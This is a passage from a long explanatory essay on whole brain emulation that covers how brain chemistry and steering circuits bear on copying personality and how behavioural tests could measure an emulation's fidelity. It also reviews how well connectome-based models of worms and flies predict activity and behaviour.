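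This complicates Hayworth's plan to look up each neuron's properties by its type. One library entry could cover a vast number of neurons in the cortex but perhaps only a few thousand in the hypothalamus, where researchers would need a great many entries. But the atlases are better evidence that steering circuits are hard to model than that these circuits differ much from person to person. The review also isn't an independent endorsement of the theory, since Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing.

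### Uploading a personality

An older argument from online discussions of uploading holds that people would want their personality to survive the procedure, and that a working model of their brain's functions may not be enough for that. Alcohol predictably changes how many people behave while leaving most of their brain's wiring unchanged. We call the result a mood mainly because it wears off, so the effects of a hormone level that stays high for decades are harder to dismiss as a mood. On this argument, a complete upload would need the person's own body chemistry and perhaps the nerves outside the brain.

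By the same argument, an uploaded person might prefer an improved mixture of brain chemicals, since nobody chose the one they ended up with. This is hard to reconcile with the goal of preserving what the person wants, because any mixture the emulation runs on will influence which changes look like improvements. An anxious person might choose to be calmer, and the calmer version might then see no need for the caution that the original valued.

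### Copying the cortex first

Some writers worry that the first working emulations will leave out most of the steering subsystem. A commenter on the forum post *Straightforward Steps to Marginally Improve Odds of Whole Brain Emulation* argued that the cortex is probably the easiest part to get working because it is relatively uniform and its output is easier to check. A team can give an emulation problems to solve and count the right answers, but it is much harder to tell whether the emulation gets angry at the right times. People often expect emulations to be trustworthy because they would have whatever makes humans caring and wise. The commenter argued that this reason no longer applies if the builders leave out much of the brain machinery behind those traits.

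The comment links to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, in which TsviBT makes a similar case. TsviBT calls the structures beneath the cortex "especially value-laden" and expects them to take substantially more scientific work to model because they are more varied. Builders would also fill gaps in the emulation by trying things until something works. If they judge success by whether the emulation can solve problems, nothing in that process would push it towards the original person's values.

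*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that many partial emulations will come before a whole one, and that AI companies would probably take over any powerful ones. It distinguishes reproducing the parts of the brain that produce intelligence from reproducing a whole person. A company that wanted only the intelligence might have little reason to reproduce the rest of the brain.

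Human variation suggests that a person can be intelligent without caring about others. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but aren't motivated by it. However, a cortex with no steering subsystem might have no reason to work on anything, since Byrnes holds that all motivation ultimately comes from that subsystem. A builder who wanted useful work from it would have to supply some other reward. An emulation with a person's knowledge and a substitute set of drives, chosen by whoever needed the work done, is therefore a more likely danger than an intelligent emulation with no drives.

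This argument applies only to incomplete emulations. A project that modelled the hypothalamus and brainstem as carefully as the cortex would avoid the problem, though how hard that would be is a separate dispute.

### How hard the chemistry is to model

Sandberg and Bostrom thought a model of all the modulatory interactions was probably crucial and called it "a sizeable challenge". Their "minor" rating for difficulty, like their likelihood rating, covers only the undiscovered modulators, which they expected to resemble the known ones. They estimated from the number of unmatched receptors that around 50 might remain to be found. They rated both the body's chemistry and the spread of chemicals between cells as medium problems.

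People who think chemistry sets motivation find even the narrower rating optimistic. Adding one more modulator is a minor job only if researchers already know how to model the first 200, and Byrnes (2023) argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that they don't. Some receptors open a channel and let charged particles through, which is easy to model. Many others start a chain of reactions inside the cell that can have almost any effect over almost any length of time. It might alter how the neuron learns, which genes it uses or how much of a peptide it makes. Researchers would have to work out these effects experimentally for each kind of neuron.

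His best example comes from the hypothalamus. While a mother is suckling, her oxytocin neurons fire together in bursts every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions connect these cells, so even a perfect map of the synapses would show no connection between them. Researchers took about twenty years to find an explanation for how the cells fire together. A 2008 computer model reproduced the bursts by having the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals into the surrounding fluid from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

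The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite view in *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations. He argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be well isolated from the rest of the cell. He points out that artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers could identify the relevant signals and ignore everything else. But those devices feed signals into a living brain whose steering circuits are intact, so they don't test whether an emulation could do without the details of those circuits. The isolation argument also gives little reason to leave out neuromodulators, because they are signals themselves.

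Byrnes leaves open the possibility of emulation, but he thinks researchers will have to understand what each steering circuit does and program that function directly. For the oxytocin neurons, this could be as simple as a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling. This approach would preserve the function without most of the biology, so his position requires less biological detail than his examples first suggest.

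### Whether a generic steering subsystem would do

Hayworth's idea of shared machinery could extend to the steering subsystem. If the genome specifies most of its circuits, they should be much the same in everyone. Every emulation could then use the same hypothalamus and brainstem, like the roadmap's generic spinal cord. Another commenter on *Straightforward Steps* thought this kind of project was manageable because a mouse atlas contains only a few thousand types of neuron to characterise.

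A generic model would largely resolve the worry about a copied cortex. The emulation would get hungry, lonely and ashamed like a human, and it would probably care about other people. That might be enough for someone worried about the safety of emulations, but it isn't enough for someone who wants a particular person back, because the same drives can differ greatly in strength from person to person. Byrnes suspects that such differences help explain psychopathy and autism, although he calls this speculation.

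The person's genome would not show all of those differences, because steering circuits can change during life. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance can alter the relative strength of an animal's drives. A generic model could also conflict with what the copy has learned. The copy's assessors would still predict the original person's reactions, and new experience would gradually retrain them to predict average reactions instead.

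### People who stay themselves as their chemistry changes

Brain chemistry changes a good deal over an ordinary day as people wake up, drink coffee, get hungry, lose their temper and fall asleep, yet their friends still recognise them. If personality survives these changes, perhaps it could survive in an emulation whose dopamine is slightly wrong. The point about spinal injury comes up again in the discussion of *Uploads are impossible*, and Byrnes concedes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that people can also adapt to losing a gland.

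These cases are good evidence that personality doesn't depend on holding every chemical at an exact level. They are weaker evidence that a permanent error would be harmless. After a bad night, a person's steering circuits bring them back to their usual state, but an emulation with the wrong circuits would return to the wrong state. People worry about lasting changes, and some marriages end because one partner no longer seems like the same person. Spinal cord injury and the loss of a gland also leave the hypothalamus and brainstem in place, so neither shows what would happen if the builder of an emulation replaced them.

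### Evidence that could decide between the two views

The most direct test would be to change the chemistry of a nervous system without changing its wiring. If animals then pursue different things but perform learned tasks as well as before, a connectome alone cannot predict what they want. If they only pursue the same things faster or slower, the view that wiring determines what they want could still be right, with a few adjustments for energy and mood. In people, researchers would also need to know whether a chemical change alters what someone endorses on reflection, and whether the effect lasts.

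The case for a generic model depends on how much steering circuits vary between people, which nobody has measured properly. Chen and Macosko point out that losing 30% of the cells in some better-studied cell populations is enough to cause symptoms, but many cell types in these circuits are so rare that the same proportional loss might be only a few hundred cells. Conventional counting couldn't distinguish that loss from ordinary variation. A useful study would count these cells and map their receptors in many donated brains, then compare the results with personality ratings collected while the donors were alive. If the differences were small or unrelated to temperament, standard circuits would be a reasonable substitute.

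Byrnes would like wiring diagrams of the human hypothalamus and brainstem, combined with maps of peptides and receptors. He prefers human data because he suspects the drives behind our social behaviour may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Animal studies might therefore establish how chemistry affects hunger or fear but still be a poor guide to how it affects loyalty or ambition.

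Once researchers can emulate small animals well, they could test the division by combining the learning subsystem of a bold animal with the steering subsystem of a timid one. If the hybrid stayed bold, most of the temperament must have been in the learned wiring. If it kept the bold animal's memories but avoided open spaces, a builder would also need to copy the individual's steering circuits.

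## The view that tests of behaviour should set the level of detail

Hayworth and his critics disagree about which parts of the brain make someone who they are, but both start from the biology. A third view starts from behaviour and holds that a copy is good enough when it passes the right tests, whatever its level of detail. Builders could begin with a coarse model and add detail only where the model behaves differently from the original person.

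On this view, the detail an emulation needs depends on what the tests measure. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple to upload humans, includes a common argument for ignoring most of a cell's chemistry. The argument is that people react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster, and chemicals cannot diffuse far in that time. The processing that matters must therefore happen at synapses or electrically, across cell membranes. This argument is reasonable for a test of how someone responds within a second, but not for a test of motivation over an afternoon.

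### Fidelity as a measured match

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation's measured characteristics match those of the original person. They would build the model with the highest fidelity a given budget allows. They consider individual cells a plausible level to start from, but point out that a real system has no single correct scale at which to model it.

The roadmap's eleven levels cover only some of the choices. A detailed model of one neuron can have thousands of electrical compartments. Engineers can merge these into a few, but the error grows gradually as they merge more, and there is no established rule for when to stop. They must also choose how often the model updates. Halving the time step typically doubles the computing, but too long a step can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. The budget for tracing neurons in the scan matters too, because missed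 synapses could erase or distort memories. Nobody knows in advance which improvement would help most for the money, so Linssen and Koene want tests to guide the choice.

An emulation should match the original person's results on behavioural tests, not outperform them. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Likewise, a copy of a lazy person should be lazy, and a builder who made it more diligent would lower its fidelity.

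Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations of different quality at different prices, and they suggest that regulations could set a minimum quality. Someone might sensibly accept a slightly worse memory to save money. Accepting a less accurate copy of their motives is riskier, because the emulation may not mind the loss.

### Learning the person from data

Supporters of "lo-fi uploading" would leave out most of the biology. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a two-day meeting near Oxford, describes their plan for a mouse. Cameras and microphones would record the animal throughout its life, and software would train an artificial neural network to make a virtual mouse behave as the real one did. The team would then scan the real brain's connectome to check that the network and the brain were functionally equivalent. They would judge success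 by comparing how a two-year-old mouse and its model reacted to new tasks. They estimated the cost at about $10 million. Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023), a summary of the group's presentation, adds that the team might save money by scanning only selected parts at high resolution.

A member of the group later explained the reasoning in an online comment. Behaviour contains indirect information about the computation that produced it, so a network trained on enough behaviour should recover some of that computation. Engineers already use this method, called distillation, to copy one artificial network into another. A second network could then learn to predict the settings of the behaviour-trained network from brain scans. The commenter thought the distribution of receptor proteins was many levels of detail below anything this method needs.

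A network trained on behaviour alone is a simulation, however well it performs. Brain data would bring it closer to an emulation by ruling out networks that produce the same behaviour differently from the brain, but this takes a great deal of data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, which suggests that a highly predictive model would need almost ten times as many recordings as now exist. They think models with few biological assumptions could in theory work for small animals. But nobody can record the whole brain of a large mammal in enough detail.

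*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model could predict people's answers and choices without any brain data. The researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys and economic games. The model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then predicted answers and choices that the researchers had withheld from it. The participants repeated the same measures two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

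| What the model predicted | From demographics only | From interview and surveys | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a social survey (accuracy) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Big Five personality traits (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Choices in games with real money (average error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Knowing more about a person helped the model predict their opinions and how they would describe their own personality, but not what they would do with money. This is a reason not to judge a copy's motives by its questionnaire answers. It is weaker evidence against lo-fi uploading itself, because the model had only people's own accounts of their lives, whereas the mouse project would use a lifetime of observed behaviour.

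### Understanding each part

Byrnes also cares more about what a piece of brain does than about its biological level, but he expects that copying it without understanding it will usually fail. His examples include the oxytocin neurons that fire together during suckling, and learned disgust. An animal learns to avoid a new taste if it feels sick a few hours after eating, but not if it feels sick within minutes or after several days. One study found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, where a new taste starts two chemical processes after 15 to 30 minutes. One process ends about three hours after the taste, and the other after about eight.

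If researchers assumed that these neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input, they would collect data that made no sense. But someone building an emulation who knew what the neurons do could simply write a rule that links nausea to new tastes from the past few hours.

In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, certain synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal out through a dendrite. Software that treated every dendrite as an input would get the direction of that signal wrong. Byrnes suspects that there are many such oddities, perhaps as many as there are functional circuits. He puts the number of circuits at no more than the low thousands, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the brain and the rest of the body. If he is right, working out what each circuit does might take no more effort than cataloguing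 every type of component.

Knowing what each circuit is for also helps when a model goes wrong, because builders can then test each circuit separately. A test of the whole person can show that the copy is too passive, but not which omitted detail is responsible. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* worries about "endless parameter-fiddling", in which a very good fit hides a bad model. Builders who understood the circuits would still need the individual's settings for each one.

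Byrnes sees a danger in his own approach, because understanding the circuits behind a person's drives would make those drives easier to replace. For safety he would prefer a copy that nobody could modify, but he doesn't think there is a workable way to make one.

### The proposed test battery

Linssen and Koene want to test both the simulated network and the emulated person. For the network, they would compare firing rates, the gaps between spikes, correlations between different cells' activity, and responses to stimuli. Researchers can't yet read the meaning of most spike patterns, so a mismatch at this level may be hard to interpret.

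Proponents of this view would test the person with established psychological tests. In the N-back test of working memory, someone watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one shown N steps earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly people change strategy when the feedback changes. Other tests cover planning, attention, language, dexterity and social understanding. Personalised tests would check for particular memories and professional skills.

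The battery covers personality much less thoroughly. Linssen and Koene write that an emulation should reproduce individual traits, with examples including tests of prosocial behaviour, a questionnaire about self-regulation and scales for mystical experience. They don't specify a general personality inventory, though one would be easy to add. None of their examples measures how hard someone will work for a goal or what they would give up for it, so an emulation with no ambition could still do well on nearly everything listed.

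They call even a comprehensive battery of behavioural tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. Researchers have not agreed on which tests to include or what score counts as a pass. Some biological processes may also affect behaviour in ways that only a specially designed test would reveal.

Linssen and Koene think it reasonable to expect a person's personality, needs, desires and goals to shift after they leave a biological body. For example, someone who no longer has to eat or grow old might reasonably lose interest in saving for retirement. To separate such changes from faults in the model, Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload. That would catch sudden changes, but a weakened drive might take weeks to show.

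Another way to separate the effects of upheaval from those of missing detail would be to run several copies from the same scan at two levels of detail. All the copies would have gone through the same upheaval, so a consistent difference in goals between the coarse and fine copies would be evidence that the missing detail caused it. Linssen and Koene recommend this kind of comparison for technical settings such as the time step. The comparison would not reveal a fault that both versions shared.

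### What a fair test of motivation needs

In most proposals the scan destroys the brain, so a team would have to measure the original person thoroughly beforehand. One measurement of each trait is too few, because people are not perfectly consistent. When Park and colleagues repeated a survey after two weeks, participants gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time, and it would be unfair to demand more of a copy.

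Suppose a woman scores 62 out of 100 on an invented scale of persistence, and her copy scores 56 on its first test. When either of them repeats the test, the scores vary around a usual level with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between a single score from each then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. If nothing had changed, 95% of differences would fall within 8.3 points of zero, so a 6-point drop could easily be chance.

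The 6-point drop could also be real. If the copy's usual score had fallen by 6 points, a single comparison would detect the change only about 29% of the time. Testing the woman and her copy nine times each would cut the standard deviation of the difference between their averages to 3 × √(2/9), or about 1.4 points. Chance differences would then usually be within 2.8 points, and a true 6-point drop would almost always show up. This assumes that practice doesn't change the scores.

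The team also has to decide how much change is acceptable. If the limit is 5 points, the fair rule is to pass the copy only when the whole 95% range around the measured difference lies within that limit. If the person and the copy each took nine tests, the copy would pass only if the measured difference were no more than about 2.2 points. If each took one test, no copy could pass, because the uncertainty alone would exceed the limit. Without this rule, a careless team could pass a bad copy by using a noisy test. An emulation meant to run for decades would need a longer baseline, since personality normally changes over the years.

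Questionnaires are a poor measure of motivation on their own. Recording when the person stops working on a tedious task for a reward they care about would be more informative. But real stakes don't guarantee a precise measurement. In the games Park and colleagues used, participants' choices on retest differed from their first choices by 0.21 on average, not far below the model's error of 0.27 to 0.29. A test of motivation should therefore use many choices spread over weeks.

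The stakes also have to be real for the copy. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a research proposal about AI imitations of particular people, suggests separately varying whether an imitation believes its operator can reset it and whether the operator actually resets it. It predicts that caution and commitment depend on the belief. If that also holds for emulations, one that expects its operator to restore it from a backup might take risks the original never would, even if the builders had copied every drive correctly.

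Some of the judges should know the person well. Brunet scores a stranger, a colleague and a spouse separately, by how often each can tell the original from the copy. A judge's advantage is |2 × accuracy − 1|, so a judge who is right 50% of the time has an advantage of 0, and one who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. Brunet would also control the length of the test separately from the amount of conversation, because ten exchanges over six months can reveal different faults from ten thousand in a week. These changes would make the roadmap's personalised Turing test, the strong form of criterion 6a, much more demanding.

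Relatives do seem to notice the changes in character that such a test needs to detect. Brunet cites a study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative disease, in which loss of moral character did more than memory loss to make a patient seem like a different person. But the caregivers knew the patients were ill, and a husband who knows he is talking to a copy of his wife may look for faults or refuse to see them. He should instead compare the copy's answers with ones his wife recorded before the scan, without knowing which are hers. Brunet knows of no published study in which judges interacted with even an AI imitation of a person over weeks or months.

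### What more detail costs

Zanichelli and colleagues roughly estimate how much computing different neuron models need. The last column below multiplies their estimates by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. It excludes synapses, which often account for most of the computing.

| Neuron model | What it represents | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for all neurons |
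|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage that builds up, leaks away and triggers a spike at a threshold | 4 to 40 | About 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | A voltage and a recovery process, which together can produce bursts and other firing patterns | 10 to 40 if run coarsely, up to thousands if run finely | About 10^15 to 3 × 10^15 if run coarsely |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Separate currents through different ion channels | A few hundred to well over 1,000 | About 10^16 to 10^17 or more |

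Dividing each Hodgkin-Huxley neuron into five compartments would multiply the computation it needs by roughly five. Simulating individual atoms would take far more. Even on specialised hardware, atomic simulations usually cover a few microseconds at most, while many ion channels take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

A builder who followed Linssen and Koene would use whichever of these models passed every test with the least computation. This could reduce the computation more than a hundredfold, which creates strong pressure to accept a weak set of tests. Better software could ease that pressure. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives could reduce the total computation by a few orders of magnitude, though this method suits Hodgkin-Huxley neurons poorly because their voltages change continuously. Memory and the links between chips are also bottlenecks, and both have improved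 much more slowly than raw computing power.

We probably can't infer much from these figures about how hard it would be to preserve motivation. Most neuromodulator levels change far more slowly than voltages, so tracking them might add relatively little computing. Measuring one person's receptors and working out their effects would be harder.

### Situations nobody has tested

The main objection to this view is that tests mostly sample familiar situations, while values matter most in unfamiliar ones. An honest accountant may go her whole career without being offered a serious bribe. Two models of her could match her on every test and still respond differently to a first offer. The problem is worse for an emulation because its operator could duplicate it, speed it up or delete it, which would make even its ordinary life unfamiliar. By then the original person would usually be gone, so nobody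 could ask them how they would respond.

Linssen and Koene would reply that a model based on mechanisms should do better in new situations than one fitted to behaviour. They compare a statistical weather model, based on recent temperatures and rainfall, with a detailed simulation of air currents. The two might make much the same predictions, but Linssen and Koene would expect the simulation to cope better with conditions nobody had adjusted it for. Similarly, if the accountant's honesty comes from how her brain weighs shame, fear and loyalty, a copy of that process should refuse the bribe even if nobody had tested how it responds to bribes.

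This is a good reason to prefer copied mechanisms to a network trained only on behaviour. But it also weakens the claim that tests alone can set the level of detail, because a model can generalise correctly only if it includes the mechanisms that matter in the new situation. Suppose a builder leaves out a receptor that affects behaviour only under severe stress, because no test detected its absence. The emulation will still be a mechanistic model, but it will behave wrongly under severe stress.

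Researchers can reduce this risk by disturbing the system as well as observing it. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest combining tests of behaviour and neural activity with experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. Current benchmarks are much narrower. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, tests how well a model can use 10 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons to predict the next 30 seconds, which is too short a time to show most changes in motivation.

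A team could record how a human volunteer's choices change after a sleepless night, a missed meal or a dose of a familiar drug, and later repeat the same disturbances in the emulation. An emulation that responded correctly to disturbances its builders had not used to adjust it would be much more convincing than one that matched the person only on ordinary days. The emulation would need hunger signals and some representation of the drug's effects to take such a test, so a serious test of motivation requires more biology than a wiring diagram contains.

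## Does a wiring diagram predict behaviour? Evidence from worms and flies

Biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of two adult animals, the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. These maps allow the most direct test of the wiring view so far, because researchers can build models from them and check whether the models behave like the animals. The models have done surprisingly well on reflexes, such as a fly extending its mouthparts towards sugar. They have done much worse at predicting how activity spreads through a whole nervous system, and none of them reproduces hunger.

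### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

The worm has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. If wiring alone could predict activity in any animal, it should do so in this one. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons became active under a laser and glowed more brightly when active. They used the laser to activate one neuron for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the others in the head. Thirty seconds later, they activated another.

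Researchers tested 113 worms and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs (6%), the second neuron responded to the first consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

The team then compared these responses with a computer model of the same wiring. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and used gene expression to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Because one neuron can reach another through several intermediaries, the model included every route.

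Neurons that the model predicted would respond strongly did respond more strongly on average. But its R² was below zero, meaning its predictions were less accurate overall than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons. Many pairs joined by a direct synapse showed no detectable functional connection.

Hayworth could reply that this model relied on synapse counts and standard assumptions, not on measured synaptic strengths and a library of cell types. Randi and colleagues tested part of that reply by fitting the strength and sign of every connection on the map to their measurements. The fit improved but remained poor. However, the worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain crawls at a fifth of normal speed or less, so signals may travel differently in healthy worms.

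### Signals that bypass the synapses

Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides and other chemicals outside synapses, to see how much these chemicals contribute. The clearest difference involved a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. In normal worms, stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron where the wiring model predicted none. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

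A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second, which weakens the argument that chemicals diffuse too slowly to matter for quick reactions. That argument may be stronger for people, because peptides would have much further to travel in a human brain than in a worm about a millimetre long.

The mutants matched the wiring model better than normal worms did, but still poorly, so the peptides missing from the model explain only part of the mismatch. Errors in the assumed properties of cells and synapses could account for much of the rest.

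The chemical signals can be mapped too. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which carry each receptor, and which peptides activate which receptors. The resulting network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that biologists had hardly studied. It predicted that the two AVD neurons, left and right, can respond to their own peptides and so should be able to signal to each other. Randi and colleagues found that they do, although they have almost no wiring between them.

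*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had earlier mapped signalling by the monoamines, a family of chemicals that includes dopamine and serotonin. In that network, a few hub neurons send signals to many others. Both maps show only possible communication, because a neuron may carry a receptor for a chemical but be too far from the source to receive much of it. They also depend on gene expression data, which a scan of the wiring does not collect.

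BAAIWorm, a model that researchers in Beijing published in 2024, has far more detail inside each cell. It simulates 136 neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels, and a soft body in fluid. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as real worms do. To achieve this, its builders had to go beyond the wiring diagram and adjust the connections until activity in different neurons was correlated as it is in recorded worms. The model leaves out neuropeptides and learning, so nothing in it would make a starved worm behave differently from a well-fed one. A model can therefore include the ion channels of the roadmap's level 5 and still have no drives.

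### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, the fly brain model is about as simple as a spiking model can be. It has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The team used the connectome for the wiring and software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. Every neuron follows the same two equations, where v is its voltage in millivolts, g is its current input and time is in milliseconds:

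20 × dv/dt = (−52 − v) + g and 5 × dg/dt = −g

The neuron's voltage rests at −52 mV, and the neuron fires when the voltage passes −45 mV. Each incoming spike changes g by 0.275 mV for every synapse in that connection. It raises g if the synapses are excitatory and lowers it if they are inhibitory. The team adjusted only this 0.275 mV value. Because g fades quickly, a burst of input raises the voltage by only about 16% of what it adds to g, so a resting neuron needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire.

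The researchers switched on simulated neurons that detect sugar or touch, then compared the results with experiments on real flies. Their main measure for feeding was the activity of a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the mouthparts. Switching on the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths.

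| What the model had to predict | How it did |
|---|---|
| Which cell types respond to sugar | Correct for all ten known types |
| Which of those ten can trigger feeding movements alone | Correct for eight |
| Which of 106 cell types lift the mouthparts when switched on | Predicted 11, of which 10 did; missed 4 others |
| Which neurons flies need in order to respond to water | Correct for five of six predicted to matter and four of five predicted not to |
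| Which of two groups of touch neurons strongly activates a grooming neuron | Correct, although both groups connect to it directly |

The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, would suppress feeding movements, and they did so in real flies. Biologists had thought that these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt.

Across 164 predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. That figure is high partly because most of the 106 cell types tested for an effect on the mouthparts have none. The model was right about 95% of these cell types, but always predicting no movement would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. Without that set of tests, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with identical neurons and no training.

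The model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so there was no activity for Phantom to suppress. The model also underestimated the importance of another cell type, Usnea. When the researchers disrupted Usnea's ability to process peptides, flies behaved as though the cells were switched off. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever neuromodulators or signals outside synapses are important, and those circuits are the most likely to matter for motivation.

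### Filling in the unknown properties

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found the missing cell properties by training a network built from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. The network had 734 unknown values for the properties of neurons and synapses, which a computer adjusted until the network could detect motion in videos. The researchers used no recordings of neural activity in training, but the simulated neurons responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

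This is good evidence that wiring plus a known purpose can reveal a great deal about cells nobody has measured. The same method would be harder to apply to motivation, because a programmer can score a network on detecting motion, but nobody knows how to score it on having the right amount of ambition. Training also finds settings that perform a task well. It is reasonable to assume that a fly's visual system has such settings, since evolution has refined vision in every fly, but training would tend to remove the quirks that distinguish individuals.

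Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used two artificial networks to study whether a wiring diagram predicts neural activity. The "teacher" represents the real brain. The "student" has the same connections and synaptic strengths, but unknown cell properties, such as how easily each neuron fires. They found that a student can learn to perform the teacher's task while its internal activity remains quite different from the teacher's. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the result as showing that a fixed wiring diagram "admits many dynamical solutions".

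Loops are one reason two circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave differently. In a ring of neurons that excite one another, each trip around the ring might preserve 90% of the activity if the cells are slightly hard to excite. Only 12% would be left after 20 trips, and the circuit would settle down. If the cells are slightly easier to excite, each trip might increase the activity by 10%. It would then be almost seven times as strong after 20 trips, and the circuit would keep itself active.

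A loop of this kind appeared when Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied Shiu's equations to the whole brain and nerve cord of a female fly in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). In their model, an odour activated 68% of the neurons that form memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, and most of those activated neurons kept firing after the odour had gone. The researchers could bring the figure into the normal range by reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, but they knew how far to reduce it only because others had recorded from living flies.

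More encouragingly, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recordings from a small fraction of the neurons can be enough to predict the activity of the rest. The neurons influence one another through known connections, so cell properties that reproduce the recorded activity usually have to produce the right activity in the other neurons too. Researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons are most useful to record. This supports Koene's wish for recordings as well as a scan, and helps explain why the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey were more optimistic about emulations that use recordings from the same animal.

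For a person, though, the recordings would have to cover states such as hunger and fear. Recordings from a calm volunteer would reveal little about the properties of a neuron that is active only in those states, and nobody could make the missing recordings later from a preserved brain.

### Flies with simulated bodies

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, cleans its antennae and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the virtual fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and attributed this to the wiring, the synapse counts, the map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the simple neuron equations. Shiu, who now works at Eon, had already reported 91% for the model without a body. Shiu's figure measured how well the model predicted the effects of stimulating or silencing specific neurons, not how closely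 a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The wiring determined which output neurons became active when the fly tasted sugar or when virtual dust touched its antennae. The team used a few of those neurons as controls, including two for steering and one for forward speed, and set by hand how strongly each affected the body. The walking came from software trained to imitate real flies. The simulated visual system had little influence on behaviour.

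*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a realistic walk proves little. The researchers connected a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body and trained the interface between them until the fly walked. Reviewers criticised the study for its own lack of rigour and noted that Eon had published no paper or code to test, but the warning is sound. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network might also make Eon's fly walk, and Shiu agrees that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

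Minnick and colleagues compared the real wiring with a shuffled version, without training either. Their virtual flies reached an average of 30.25 out of 32 odour sources with the real wiring and 5.8 with the shuffled wiring. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and found that a rule the first team had written by hand turned the fly towards the stronger smell. The network contributed one number, which set whether the fly approached and how strongly.

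Minnick and colleagues disclosed the steering rule and wrote that their experiment didn't show the connectome computing the turn. The connectome did supply a number for the balance between approach and avoidance, which resembles a motive. But the neurons that produced it fired about equally whatever the odour was, so the virtual fly was attracted to everything it smelled. When Muñoz Arias switched off the rule, the fly did no better than a random walk. When he left the rule on and fixed the number at +1, the fly reached 23.5 odour sources with the real wiring and 22.9 with shuffled wiring. In his version with a male fly's wiring, shuffled networks were also attracted to odours and reached more sources than the real one.

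His main experiments used maps of two complete nervous systems, one female and one male. The male map has about 166,700 neurons and covers the brain and the nerve cord.

| Virtual fly | What the wiring supplied | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Which output neurons respond to sugar and dust | Links from those neurons to movements, and trained walking software |
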